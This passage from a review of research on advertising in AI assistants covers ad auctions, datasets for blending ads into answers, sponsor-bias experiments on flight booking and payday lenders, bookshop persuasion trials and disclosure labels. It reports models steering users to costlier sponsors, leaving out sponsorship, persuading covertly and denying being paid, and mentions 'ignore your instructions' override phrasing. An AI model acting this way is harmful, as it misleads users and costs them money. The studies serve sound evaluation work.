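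Advertisers bid on broad categories, or *genres*, such as hotels and airlines, and the platform estimates how well each genre fits each gap in the answer. Suppose an airline would pay $2 for a gap where the reader is thinking about flights and $0.50 for one where the reader is thinking about hotels. After a paragraph on transport, the platform might estimate a 70% chance that the reader is thinking about flights and a 10% chance that they are thinking about hotels, which makes the gap worth $1.45 to the airline. After a paragraph on rooms, the estimates might be 10% and 80%, which makes the gap worth $0.60. The advertisers don't need to see the conversation. But the genres are crude, so a budget airline's bid stays the same whether the traveller wants the cheapest seat or business class. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop.

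Of these designs, Xu and colleagues' keeps the adverts and the answer most separate, because deleting the adverts restores the original answer. However, it protects the answer only from this auction, and a developer could still train its model to suggest more shopping. If the platform leaves the adverts in the conversation, they also become part of the model's input and could influence its next reply.

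### Training a model to blend adverts in

A platform can skip the auction and instruct the model to mention a product. According to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to include adverts lowered their scores on some standard benchmarks by only about 2%. A developer who tracked only those scores could easily miss the change.

In *NaiAD*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) assembled 58,999 answers containing adverts, which can be used to train a model to blend adverts in more smoothly. Language models wrote all but 623 of the answers, which came from sponsored segments in YouTube videos. Before generating the collection, the researchers had a model explain how it would connect each question to a product, and the explanations fell into four groups. Some appealed to shared values, some to a lifestyle, and some to a similar kind of craftsmanship. In the fourth group, the model identified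 an emotion behind the question and presented the product as relief. For example, if a user asked why they were always tired, a model using this technique might sympathise with the feeling of falling behind and then mention a supplement. The technique involves finding an emotional need to sell to, whereas OpenAI's current policies are meant to keep adverts away from vulnerable users.

Models that learned from the best examples scored higher on both usefulness to the user and value to the advertiser, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two need not conflict. But they measured usefulness only by whether the answer was relevant and coherent, not by whether the reader would have been better off with a different product or none.

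### How often models recommend the sponsor

When an assistant recommends a sponsor because of its system prompt, the advert is woven into the answer without an auction. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models with a system prompt that made each one the assistant of a flight-booking site. The prompt said the site earned extra commission from certain airlines, and it encouraged but did not require the model to favour them. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

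In the main task, a traveller asked for help getting from New York to Mumbai, and the model had two similar flights to choose from. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment, lists the sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and the other at $500 to $700. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference.

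In a second task, the traveller asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model mentioned the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, what it wrote about that flight. The last three columns below come from this task and count only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. The ranges cover richer and poorer travellers and, where the researchers tested both, replies with and without a reasoning step.

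| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Left out its price | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 0% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 53–77% | 0–49% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 0–9% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 0% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–4% | 0% | 95–100% |

On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64.1% of travellers who seemed wealthy, compared with 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the rate for wealthy travellers by 17.5 percentage points. It seemed to lower the rate for poorer travellers, but that average effect was within the margin of error.

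The size of the commission mattered much less than the traveller's wealth. In Maier and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% moved the rate by at most 7 points, while raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved it by about 80. The model seems to have based its recommendations more on what the traveller could pay than on what the site would earn. This spares some poorer travellers but makes rich ones more likely to get bad advice. In Wu and colleagues' test, models still recommended the expensive flight 21.4% of the time when the traveller could afford only the cheaper one.

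### What models leave out

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight in every reply to travellers who had already chosen another airline, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81–94%. The paper's figures for Claude 4.5 Opus are inconsistent, with 28% and 50% in the text but 56–90% in a table. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the chosen one, though an unrequested alternative can be useful to a traveller when it is better or cheaper.

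Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. The models promoted sponsors through emphasis and omission, which fact-checking would not catch. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, the sponsored flight should have looked better at most half the time, even ignoring its higher price, but Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably in about 95% of the replies that mentioned it.

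Models rarely left out the price, apart from some older and open ones, but on average they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time. The researchers call this concealment, though their measure counts omissions and cannot show that a model was trying to hide anything; the traveller is equally uninformed either way. Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest recommendation rate in the table but the highest rate of leaving out the sponsorship, so a test of recommendations alone would have made it look much safer than it was.

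The researchers also tested whether models would promote sponsored services. When a student asked for help with a maths problem, every model solved it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsored study service in 47% of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. The newer GPT models never did. In the last test, someone in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt instructed the model to promote them only when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted them, but all the other models tested did so more than 60% of the time. These included the newer GPT models, so a model's restraint with harmless sponsors did not predict how it would treat harmful ones.

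### What a replication found

Maier and colleagues ran the same tests on ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, and on two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. At the midpoints of the two price ranges, the sponsored flight costs $750 more. A thousand travellers who followed the open models' advice would spend about $350,000 more in total than if they had all taken the cheaper flight.

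By the researchers' count, the open models promoted payday lenders to a distressed user in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. They counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. After reading 30 replies, they estimated the overcount at below 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if none of the 30 was a warning, the true share of warnings could be nearly 10%. Even then, the open models would have promoted the lenders in more than 850 trials.

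The OpenAI results come from old models. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, whereas ChatGPT was running GPT-6 when Kong and colleagues tested it in 2026. Maier and colleagues could not get access to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 Mini. Some of their open models were new, including two released in February and April 2026, but most were small. The leading models in Wu and colleagues' test date from late 2025 and have since been replaced. The percentages therefore aren't reliable estimates for today's assistants, although models from many developers showed the same behaviour.

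The replication also showed how easily such a test can go wrong. Both groups used another language model as a judge to classify replies, and Maier and colleagues' first attempt contained three errors:

- The judge had a limit of 64 tokens for its verdict. One judge spent them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software recorded each blank as "unclear". The sponsored rate came out at 4.7% when it should have been around 65%.
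- Some models returned their answers in a field meant for reasoning. The software looked in the usual field, stored an empty reply and never sent it to the judge, which made these models seem to bring up sponsors less often than they did.
- The judge could read the models' private reasoning, which quoted the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It took this as disclosure to the traveller. The rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3%, whereas the final results put it at 72% for the open models.

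The first error alone would have made models seem to mostly ignore sponsors, and the third alone, to be admirably open about sponsorship. The corrected results still depend on which model judges the replies. In the same replies from the open models, GPT-4o found sponsored recommendations in 47%, gpt-oss-120b in 65% and GPT-4o mini in 71%.

### What travellers can do about it

Maier and colleagues then added one short sentence to the traveller's message. They tried four versions, paraphrased here with the share of replies that still recommended the sponsored flight:

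| What the traveller added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

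The paper's title attributes the fall to the table, but the last request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone lowered the open models' rate to 2.4%, so it may account for most of the fall. The researchers did not test a table without that instruction. The rate for the last request stayed below 2% with all three judges, so the result does not depend on the choice of judge.

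This defence takes little effort, and it probably works best when the traveller already knows what matters most. A table of flights makes it easy to check which is cheapest, but not which is best for a nervous flyer. A table also can't include flights that the model never received. In the experiment both flights were in the input, but a real booking site could leave out the cheaper one.

Maier and colleagues expect comparison sites and better public understanding of AI to limit how much sponsors can overcharge. They don't expect either to help people offered payday loans, who can't shop around. For those people, they see safety training as the only remedy.

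### Shopping agents that avoid sponsored items

Some models are biased against sponsors. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Allouah and colleagues, tested agents that shop for a user in a simulated online store. The agents tended to pass over products tagged "Sponsored" and to favour ones that the platform had endorsed. A product's position on the page also had a large effect, but this differed between models. The agents' preferences could change when a company upgraded its model.

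The penalty for sponsored items seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' results, but the word "sponsored" appeared in different places. In the simulated store it was a tag on a product, and an agent buying for a user could reasonably infer from it that the product's position was paid for. On the booking site it was part of an instruction from the operator, who wanted to sell those airlines' flights. An agent's treatment of sponsored items may therefore depend on whom it is working for, which Wadi and Ma varied in another study of shopping agents.

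These experiments record which product a model picks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cautions that this does not measure how well the buyer fares. An agent that avoids every sponsored product will sometimes reject the best one.

### When the operator and the user want different things

Developers have good reasons to train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages. A bank's assistant has to keep to the bank's rules even if a customer types "ignore your instructions". A hotel chain can reasonably restrict its assistant to its own hotels. But the same training is also much of the reason models follow an instruction to favour sponsors.

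When travellers in Maier and colleagues' tests told the models to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors, gpt-oss-120b still recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time, more than any other model. It never did so when the traveller asked for the cheapest acceptable flight. The researchers describe gpt-oss-120b as a strong instruction-follower, so it may have sometimes failed to follow the first request because that request conflicted with its operator's instructions. This explanation is only plausible, since it rests on one model with 100 trials per request. In practice, few travellers would think to make either request, because they can't see the system prompt.

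The operator and the user usually want the same thing. A travel site, for example, earns its commission when a traveller finds a good flight. An instruction to favour sponsors has an effect only when the model would otherwise have recommended something else. Training a model to be "helpful" does not specify whether it should help the operator or the user when their interests conflict. Wu and colleagues argue that current training methods assume a single *principal*, the party on whose behalf an agent acts, and can fail when a model serves several parties with conflicting aims.

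Wu and colleagues accept that platforms depend on satisfied users in the long run. But the risk of losing customers discourages a site from giving bad advice only if customers can notice that the advice is bad. A traveller who never learns of the $600 flight may be quite content with the $1,350 one.

What a user can fairly expect also depends on whose assistant it seems to be. People know that a hotel chain's assistant is there to sell rooms. They have less reason to expect a sales pitch from a general assistant that they also trust with medical and financial questions.

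A model could let operators decide what it talks about and still refuse to harm or mislead users on an operator's behalf. Claude 4.5 Opus came close to this with the payday lenders. The flights are a harder case, because an overpriced ticket is not dangerous and nothing the models wrote about it was false.

Telling an assistant to put users first may not be enough to stop it from promoting sponsors. Maier and colleagues still got a sponsored recommendation from GPT-4o in 26% of trials, down from 45%, when the system prompt told it to act only for the customer. In Wu and colleagues' tests, similar instructions worked on many models but backfired on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. They conclude that each website should have to show that its own assistant puts users first, whichever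 company supplied the model.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes that the assistant work only for the user. It argues that the profit motive will push platforms towards agents that serve the platform, sometimes at the consumer's expense, and that other companies can build agents for users without the platforms' cooperation. It concedes that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. Companies that start out on the user's side would face the same commercial pressure and might eventually build platform agents of their own.

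## Whether people notice, and how far their choices shift

No real travellers chose tickets in the flight-booking tests. Two other research groups have tested promotion by chatbots on people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) recorded which book people chose when an assistant was secretly promoting some of the books. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asked people what they thought of a chatbot that slipped adverts into its help with everyday tasks.

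### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, priced at $7.40 on average. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers found out only after the experiment that they could not deliver e-books, so they paid out the price of the book instead.

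The software randomly picked one in five of the books each reader saw to be sponsored, so sponsored books suited the reader no better than the others, on average. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of readers would choose a sponsored book.

The researchers ran two experiments and registered their predictions before each. The first, in January 2026, had three groups of about 400 people:

- *Search* readers used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of each page of results.
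- *Neutral chat* readers described what they wanted to an assistant, which showed them five matching books. The sponsored one came first, and all five had their original catalogue descriptions.
- *Persuasive chat* readers got the same layout, but the model wrote the descriptions. Its instructions were to push the sponsored book strongly and never reveal that it was doing so.

Two more groups of about 400 took part in February. In *labelled persuasion*, the researchers warned readers that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those products. In *concealed persuasion*, the researchers told the model to persuade readers without their noticing. Each chat used one of five leading models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

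| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 in cash | Change after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
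| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

### Wording mattered more than position

The neutral and persuasive chats used the same models and listed the books in the same order, so they differed mainly in what the model wrote. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book was 34.4 percentage points higher with the persuasive chat than with the neutral one. It was only 4.4 points higher with the neutral chat than with search, a difference that could be chance. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so a model that described all five books even-handedly would have given them no advantage. The 34.4-point increase must therefore come from the slant in the descriptions, not simply from having a model write them.

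Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' techniques into eleven types and counted how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books, and links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. Outright false claims were rare. The models were also 55 points more likely to attach a caveat or warning to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to give it a flat, perfunctory description.

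Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model criticized the alternatives. This is only a correlation, because the model chose its techniques in response to each reader. Praise for the sponsored book was also so common that the researchers had few conversations without it to compare. Still, the pattern resembles the flight-booking tests, where models promoted sponsors through emphasis and omission. This criticism would be hard for a reader to notice, since a lukewarm sentence about an unfamiliar book doesn't look like advertising.

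Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. In the concealed group, the model had to keep its descriptions to similar lengths, and the sponsored book's description averaged 29 words longer than the others, compared with 67 words longer in the persuasive chat. The gain over neutral chat was 13.8 points in the concealed group, down from 34.4 in the persuasive chat. A seller who wanted to avoid detection would lose about 60% of the effect, but the rest would still be worthwhile.

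The five models did not differ significantly within any group. With only about 80 readers per model in each group, the experiment could have missed fairly large differences. The instructions for the persuasive and concealed chats told the model that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may help explain why Claude Opus 4.5, one of the more restrained models in the flight-booking tests, did not stand out here. The results are good evidence of how well models can persuade, but not of how readily they would try to persuade customers who had not agreed to be deceived.

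### What the bookshop leaves open

The search page in this experiment did not label its sponsored books, as a real one would. The main comparison, 61.2% against 22.4%, is therefore between two kinds of undisclosed promotion.

The experiment also didn't test a labelled advert outside the assistant's own recommendations, which is how ChatGPT shows its adverts. In all four chat groups, the sponsored book was one of the five the assistant presented. Position had only a weak effect, which suggests that an advert has limited influence when the assistant doesn't argue for it. But neutral chat differs from a separate slot, so the experiment can't show how well a separate slot protects people's choices.

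Other features of the design could have increased or reduced the effect. The researchers asked readers not to look up the books elsewhere, whereas real shoppers can check reviews. Choosing an e-book also matters less than choosing a laptop or a loan, and the typical session lasted about 11 minutes. But a real advertiser would target people already likely to want its product, which could make persuasion more effective. A single session also can't show whether people become more trusting or more sceptical as they keep using an assistant.

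### What readers noticed

After choosing, readers said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored, so a reader who picked two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

In the persuasive chat, only 22.3% of readers reported any bias, but those readers were right about 80% of the books they picked out as promoted, so the promotion was fairly easy to trace once someone suspected it. At least 39% of the group chose a sponsored book and reported no bias, assuming that everyone who did report bias also chose one.

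Some reports of bias probably reflected only general suspicion. In the search group, 11.7% of readers reported bias, but only 24% of the books they picked out as promoted were actually sponsored, which is close to what guessing would produce.

Detection accuracy was highest in the labelled group, at 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted books despite a warning and visible labels. That conclusion may be too harsh, because the 35.1% is a poor measure of how many people saw the label. The question was about *bias*, and someone who saw a "Sponsored" label and took it for an ordinary advert could honestly answer that they had noticed none. The researchers suggest that people may have thought of advertising and bias as separate.

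The label's effect on choices is also uncertain. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so the disclosure may have had no effect or may have removed over 40% of the persuasive chat's gain over neutral chat. The researchers also recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the persuasive group, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than one within a single experiment.

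Disclosure clearly did not solve the problem. More than half of the readers who got both the label and the warning still chose a sponsored book, twice the share in neutral chat. One likely reason is that the label marked the sponsored book, but nothing marked the discouraging remarks about the other four, which came from the same instructions. Some models also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

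### A book or a dollar

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether readers valued the books they had been steered towards. They offered each reader $1 in cash in place of the book. They had offered $2 in a pilot, but almost everyone took the money.

Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had created "genuine conviction". It does suggest that persuaded readers liked their books about as much as other readers did. But this test was unlikely to reveal much harm, because the sponsored book was one of five close matches from lists of popular titles, so a reader steered towards it probably still got a decent book. Most readers also preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost seven dollars, so they can't have cared much which book they had.

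The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. About 152 people in the persuasive chat group had first kept their book. Most kept it again, but 26 switched to the cash, while five people switched the other way. Overall, the share keeping the book fell by 5.2 percentage points in this group, compared with 1.2 in the search group. Salvi and colleagues interpret the chat group's drop as a reaction against manipulation and warn that trust built through conversation may be fragile.

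The drop was almost as large in the labelled group, even though its readers had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books. Perhaps the label made little impression, or perhaps people were reacting to the explanation itself, which presented the study as research on manipulation by AI.

### Adverts during everyday tasks

Tang and colleagues studied a wider range of uses than shopping. They first posted the paper in 2024 and published it in a journal in December 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*.

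They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. For each conversation, the system identified the topic and compiled a profile of the user's likely age, occupation, interests and personality from what they had typed. It then picked one of ten products for that topic at random, as a stand-in for an auction, and instructed the model to mention the product subtly and favourably, add a link where possible and tailor the pitch to the user.

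The 179 participants believed they were testing the chatbot's personality. They used it for tasks such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no adverts, some saw unlabelled adverts, and some saw adverts with a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of the reply. Clicking the link showed which products the chatbot had advertised and why. Each version ran on both models, so there were six groups of about 30 people. The adverts averaged nearly eight per conversation.

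Between 67% and 88% of people in the four groups with adverts noticed products or brands in the replies, but many did not recognise them as advertising. One person assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Among the people who had the "Sponsored" link, about half (29) didn't notice it, 27 noticed it but didn't click, and four clicked. Tang's later slides for *Ads that Talk Back* give the share who noticed as 51.7% and the number who clicked as two.

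People were much more likely to ask the chatbot about the adverts than to click the link. About 18 people asked, many of them for a reply without the advert. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it said no. This was technically true because the adverts were simulated, but the participant felt lied to. Asking an assistant whether it is advertising is therefore not a reliable check.

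An advert can also end up in text that the user means to send to someone else. When one participant asked for help with a cover letter for a teaching job, the chatbot added that the applicant used Canva, a design tool, to make classroom materials. The participant noticed the sentence and reported it as inappropriate, but someone in a hurry might have sent it to an employer.

### How disclosure changed the ratings

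Participants rated the chatbot straight after the tasks. GPT-4o with unlabelled adverts scored highest of the six versions for credibility, helpfulness, relevance and convincingness. Labelling the adverts lowered GPT-4o's scores on every scale, but participants still rated the labelled version as more credible and helpful than the one without adverts.

This is milder than the paper's summary, in which people found the adverts manipulative and less trustworthy once they knew about them. Most of the hostility came later in the survey, when the questions turned to products and advertising. Some participants then felt tricked, and 26 named manipulation as a drawback of advertising through chatbots. People evidently dislike the practice when they think about it, but most didn't have it in mind while using the chatbot.

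Groups of 30 people are small, so differences between them call for caution. When participants explained in their own words whether they trusted the chatbot, their answers did not differ significantly between the six groups (p = 0.64). Their answers about whether it had changed their minds did not differ significantly either. Their feelings about the products it mentioned did, but that comparison included people who had noticed no products, so the result may partly reflect that the version without adverts named fewer products.

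Tang and Shin (2026) write in their article for general readers, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, that the adverts influenced people's choices about products. The evidence is mostly participants' self-reports, along with chat logs in which 27 people asked follow-up questions about an advertised product. Nobody had to choose between products, and only seven people clicked on any link in the chatbot's replies. The bookshop experiment is much stronger evidence that promotion changes what people choose.

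People's reactions seem to depend on the quality of the model. Participants felt more negatively about products when GPT-3.5 promoted them, and it often kept advertising after users asked it to stop. GPT-4o was better at detecting their frustration and dropping the advert. Both models are now old, and advertising would presumably be harder to notice from a model that writes better adverts and stops when someone objects.

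### Whether an assistant's credibility passes to its adverts

Some of Tang and colleagues' participants mistook advertising links for references. One trusted the chatbot because it "seemed to pull information from credible sources". The researchers think this helps explain why GPT-4o with unlabelled adverts scored so well for credibility. If they are right, users accepted the links because the chatbot had supplied them, and trusted the chatbot more because it appeared to cite well-known names. The evidence is a handful of comments, which make this plausible but can't show how common it is.

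A direct test of whether appearing in an assistant makes a product more credible would show people the same advert in several places and measure how much they trusted it in each. The nearest comparison in the bookshop study is between search and neutral chat. Sponsored books did 4.4 points better in the chat, with a margin of error from 3.9 points worse to 12.7 points better, which is not a clear advantage. A moderate effect is still possible, but the large effect appeared only when the assistant wrote in the book's favour.

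Even that large effect may not come from trust in the assistant. The descriptions might have been just as persuasive if readers had believed the bookseller wrote them. To test this, researchers would need another group that read the same text under the seller's name. The labelled group comes closest, since its readers knew the chatbot was promoting certain books, and more than half still chose one. This suggests that skilful, personal sales copy accounts for much of the effect, whoever people think is behind it.

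*LLMAdBench* (2026) compares positions more directly. It places the same advert before, early in, late in or after a fixed answer, with or without a label, and records which version readers prefer. Preference doesn't measure trust, though. A reader might prefer the advert at the end because it interrupts less, and still not believe it.

Other benchmarks, *AdSteer* (2026) and *GEM-Bench* (2025), produce "trust" scores by having a language model judge how credible users would find each answer, rather than by asking people. *GEM-Bench* also uses a model to judge whether users would notice the advert. These scores can help developers compare ways of inserting adverts, but they are weak evidence of how readers respond. The judging model reads the whole answer and is told to consider commercial bias, whereas about half of the people in Tang and colleagues' labelled groups overlooked the word "Sponsored".

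### Whether adverts damage trust in the answers

When researchers ask about adverts in chatbots in general terms, many people object. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people in April 2025, and 64.6% rated adverts in a model's answers unacceptable, while 4.2% rated them acceptable. Trust and objectivity were the most common concerns. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* reports a more relaxed attitude among 1,000 American users of AI assistants. They were not automatically against adverts, but their trust became fragile when adverts interfered with recommendations or sensitive conversations. Neither survey settles how widespread the objection is, because Xu and colleagues' sample was very small and Zappi is a consumer research company with customers in marketing.

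Opinions like these are a poor guide to how people react to adverts they haven't noticed. Readers in the bookshop's persuasive chat rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5, the same as in the neutral chat and higher than the 3.85 for search.

AdExchanger's *Can AI Chatbots Run Ads Without Losing Consumer Trust?* reports that OpenAI removed unpaid promotional content from ChatGPT because it looked like advertising and users complained. The complaints show that content can annoy people just by looking like an advert, but not that they trusted the answers any less. OpenAI's own finding that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust is more direct evidence, but OpenAI chose the measures and sells the adverts.

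Outsiders could test this with a simulated chatbot like the one Tang and colleagues built. They would show all users the same answers, put a labelled advert underneath for half the users, and ask everyone how much they trusted the answer itself.

Users rated GPT-4o highest when its adverts had no label, so a company that designed its adverts to maximise ratings would have a reason to make them harder to recognise.

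## What disclosure labels achieve

A *disclosure label* is a visible mark, such as "Ad" or "Sponsored", telling people that somebody paid for an item. American and European regulators rely heavily on labels, which allow the advert to run and leave the decision to the reader. A label works only if four conditions hold: readers see it, they understand that it means somebody paid, the label covers the promotional text, and readers then act on it, for example by discounting a claim or looking at other products.

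Losses at these steps multiply. Suppose 60% of readers see a label, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it make some allowance for it. The label has then helped 15% of readers:

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.15$$

A label helps readers only if it covers the paid content. Most research on labels comes from search pages and sponsored news articles, where the paid item is separate and easy to mark. It is therefore a better guide to whether people see and understand labels than to how labels work inside a generated answer.

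### Whether readers see the label

A label's position strongly affects how many readers notice it, and the usual position at the top of the page may be a poor one. In one of two experiments on sponsored articles, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tracked readers' eyes. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* reports that only 40% looked at a label at the top, compared with 90% for a label in the middle and 60% for one at the bottom. This may be because readers skip whatever is above the headline but are already reading when they reach a label in the middle.

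Only 17% of the people in that experiment identified the article as advertising. If the three label positions had equal numbers of readers, about 63% looked at the label, so most of those who looked still did not recognize the article as advertising.

In a later experiment, reported in Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News*, people recognised sponsored articles significantly more often when the label was both explicit and visually prominent. The prominent label had larger, heavier type and a red box.

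Screen size also affects what people look at. In *How users' knowledge of advertisements influences their viewing and selection behavior*, Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) gave 100 people ten search tasks on a computer and ten on a phone. The top adverts received significantly more attention on the phone, where little else fits on the screen. People who knew little about search advertising clicked on adverts more and were less willing to scroll down to the unpaid results. The study measured this knowledge with a questionnaire, so other differences between the participants could explain part of the pattern. The pattern still matches the same group's earlier experiments. Search Studies' *search ads* reports that people who didn't know about the adverts clicked the first one more than twice as often as other users.

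Platforms decide how visible a label is, and search engines have often made theirs fainter. In November 2010 Google replaced "Sponsored links" with "Ads". The new word was arguably clearer, but *Advertising Disclosures* (Edelman and Gilchrist, 2012) reports that the label shrank from 616 pixels to 160. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked search engines to mark adverts with more prominent shading, a prominent border, or both. A couple of years later, all but one of the major search engines had dropped the shading, according to Search Engine Land's *After FTC Guidelines, Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results*.

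### Whether readers understand it

In their other experiment, Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people a page with two stories, one of them paid for by an invented company. They varied the label's position and wording. Seventeen people, or 7%, recognised the paid story as advertising. Readers were seven times more likely to recognise it when the label included "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used a phrase like "brand voice" or "presented by".

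Edelman and Gilchrist tested the wording of advert labels on people doing live searches. Participants used a browser window that fetched results from ordinary search engines and secretly changed the labels to "Sponsored links", "Ads" or "Paid Advertisements". They had to find three websites selling a particular inflatable mattress, and then name three treatments for leukaemia. The researchers analysed results from 449 of the 723 people who finished, mainly leaving out those who had apparently searched in another window or had seen no adverts.

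Edelman and Gilchrist report that "Paid Advertisement" reduced clicks on adverts by 25% compared with "Sponsored link" and by 27% compared with "Ad". Those figures depend on statistical adjustments for age, education, income and other characteristics. The plain averages over both tasks show smaller differences:

| Label | Advert clicks per person | Fall with "Paid Advertisements" |
|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored links" | 2.31 | 18% |
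| "Ads" | 1.99 | 4% |
| "Paid Advertisements" | 1.90 | |

Random assignment should make the groups similar enough that adjusting for such characteristics changes little. Here, adjusting moved the estimate from 4% to 27%, which makes it unreliable. The researchers also excluded the people who clicked on the most links, 13 from the "Paid Advertisements" group and only three from the "Sponsored links" group, which probably made the new label look more effective. The experiment is fair evidence that plainer wording helps, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

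People who saw "Paid Advertisement" also reported more accurately how many adverts they had clicked on, which suggests that clicks fell because people understood the label, not simply because it scared them off. The label had the most effect on people without a college degree, those who used the internet little and those who had not shopped online. The experiment found no significant difference between "Sponsored links" and "Ads". In an earlier interview study that Edelman and Gilchrist cite, one person thought that "sponsored" sounded like charity.

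Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from a much larger experiment. For about six weeks in 2014, they varied the adverts that 265,975 people saw while looking for restaurants on the Zomato app. Some people saw no adverts, and others saw adverts with no label, a typical label ("Ad" or "Sponsored"), or the same label with a bold yellow highlight. The researchers reasoned that people shown the typical labels would behave like the no-label group if the labels deceived them, and like the highlight group if the labels worked.

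Calls to the advertised restaurants did not differ detectably between the usual labels and the highlighted ones, or between "Ad" and "Sponsored", but the usual labels produced more calls than no label at all. Advertising raised calls by 67% overall. Nearly all of the increase came from people who saw the advert, kept looking, and later called after opening the restaurant's unpaid listing. They seem to have treated the advert as one more piece of information.

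This is strong evidence about restaurant listings, but it has limits. A yellow highlight makes a label easier to see but doesn't explain it, so someone who doesn't know what "Sponsored" means would behave the same way in both groups. Sahni and Nair also caution that their adverts were relevant to people's searches, and that readers might respond differently to paid articles on news sites. The results don't contradict Edelman and Gilchrist's, since a label could reduce clicks without reducing purchases.

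OpenAI has left open which word ChatGPT's adverts will carry.

### Where readers prefer a labelled advert

*LLMAdBench* uses 258 real conversations. For each one, it keeps the answer and the advertised product the same but changes where the advert appears and whether it is labelled. Raters compared two positions at a time on six points, including which advert was easier to notice and which reply they preferred overall, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

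The researchers converted the judgments into a score for each of the four positions. The scores add up to 1, so an average position would score 0.25.

| Position of the advert | Preferred, no label | Preferred, with label | Easy to notice, no label | Easy to notice, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| Early in the answer | 0.234 | 0.209 | 0.046 | 0.200 |
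| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.105 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 | 0.136 | 0.091 |

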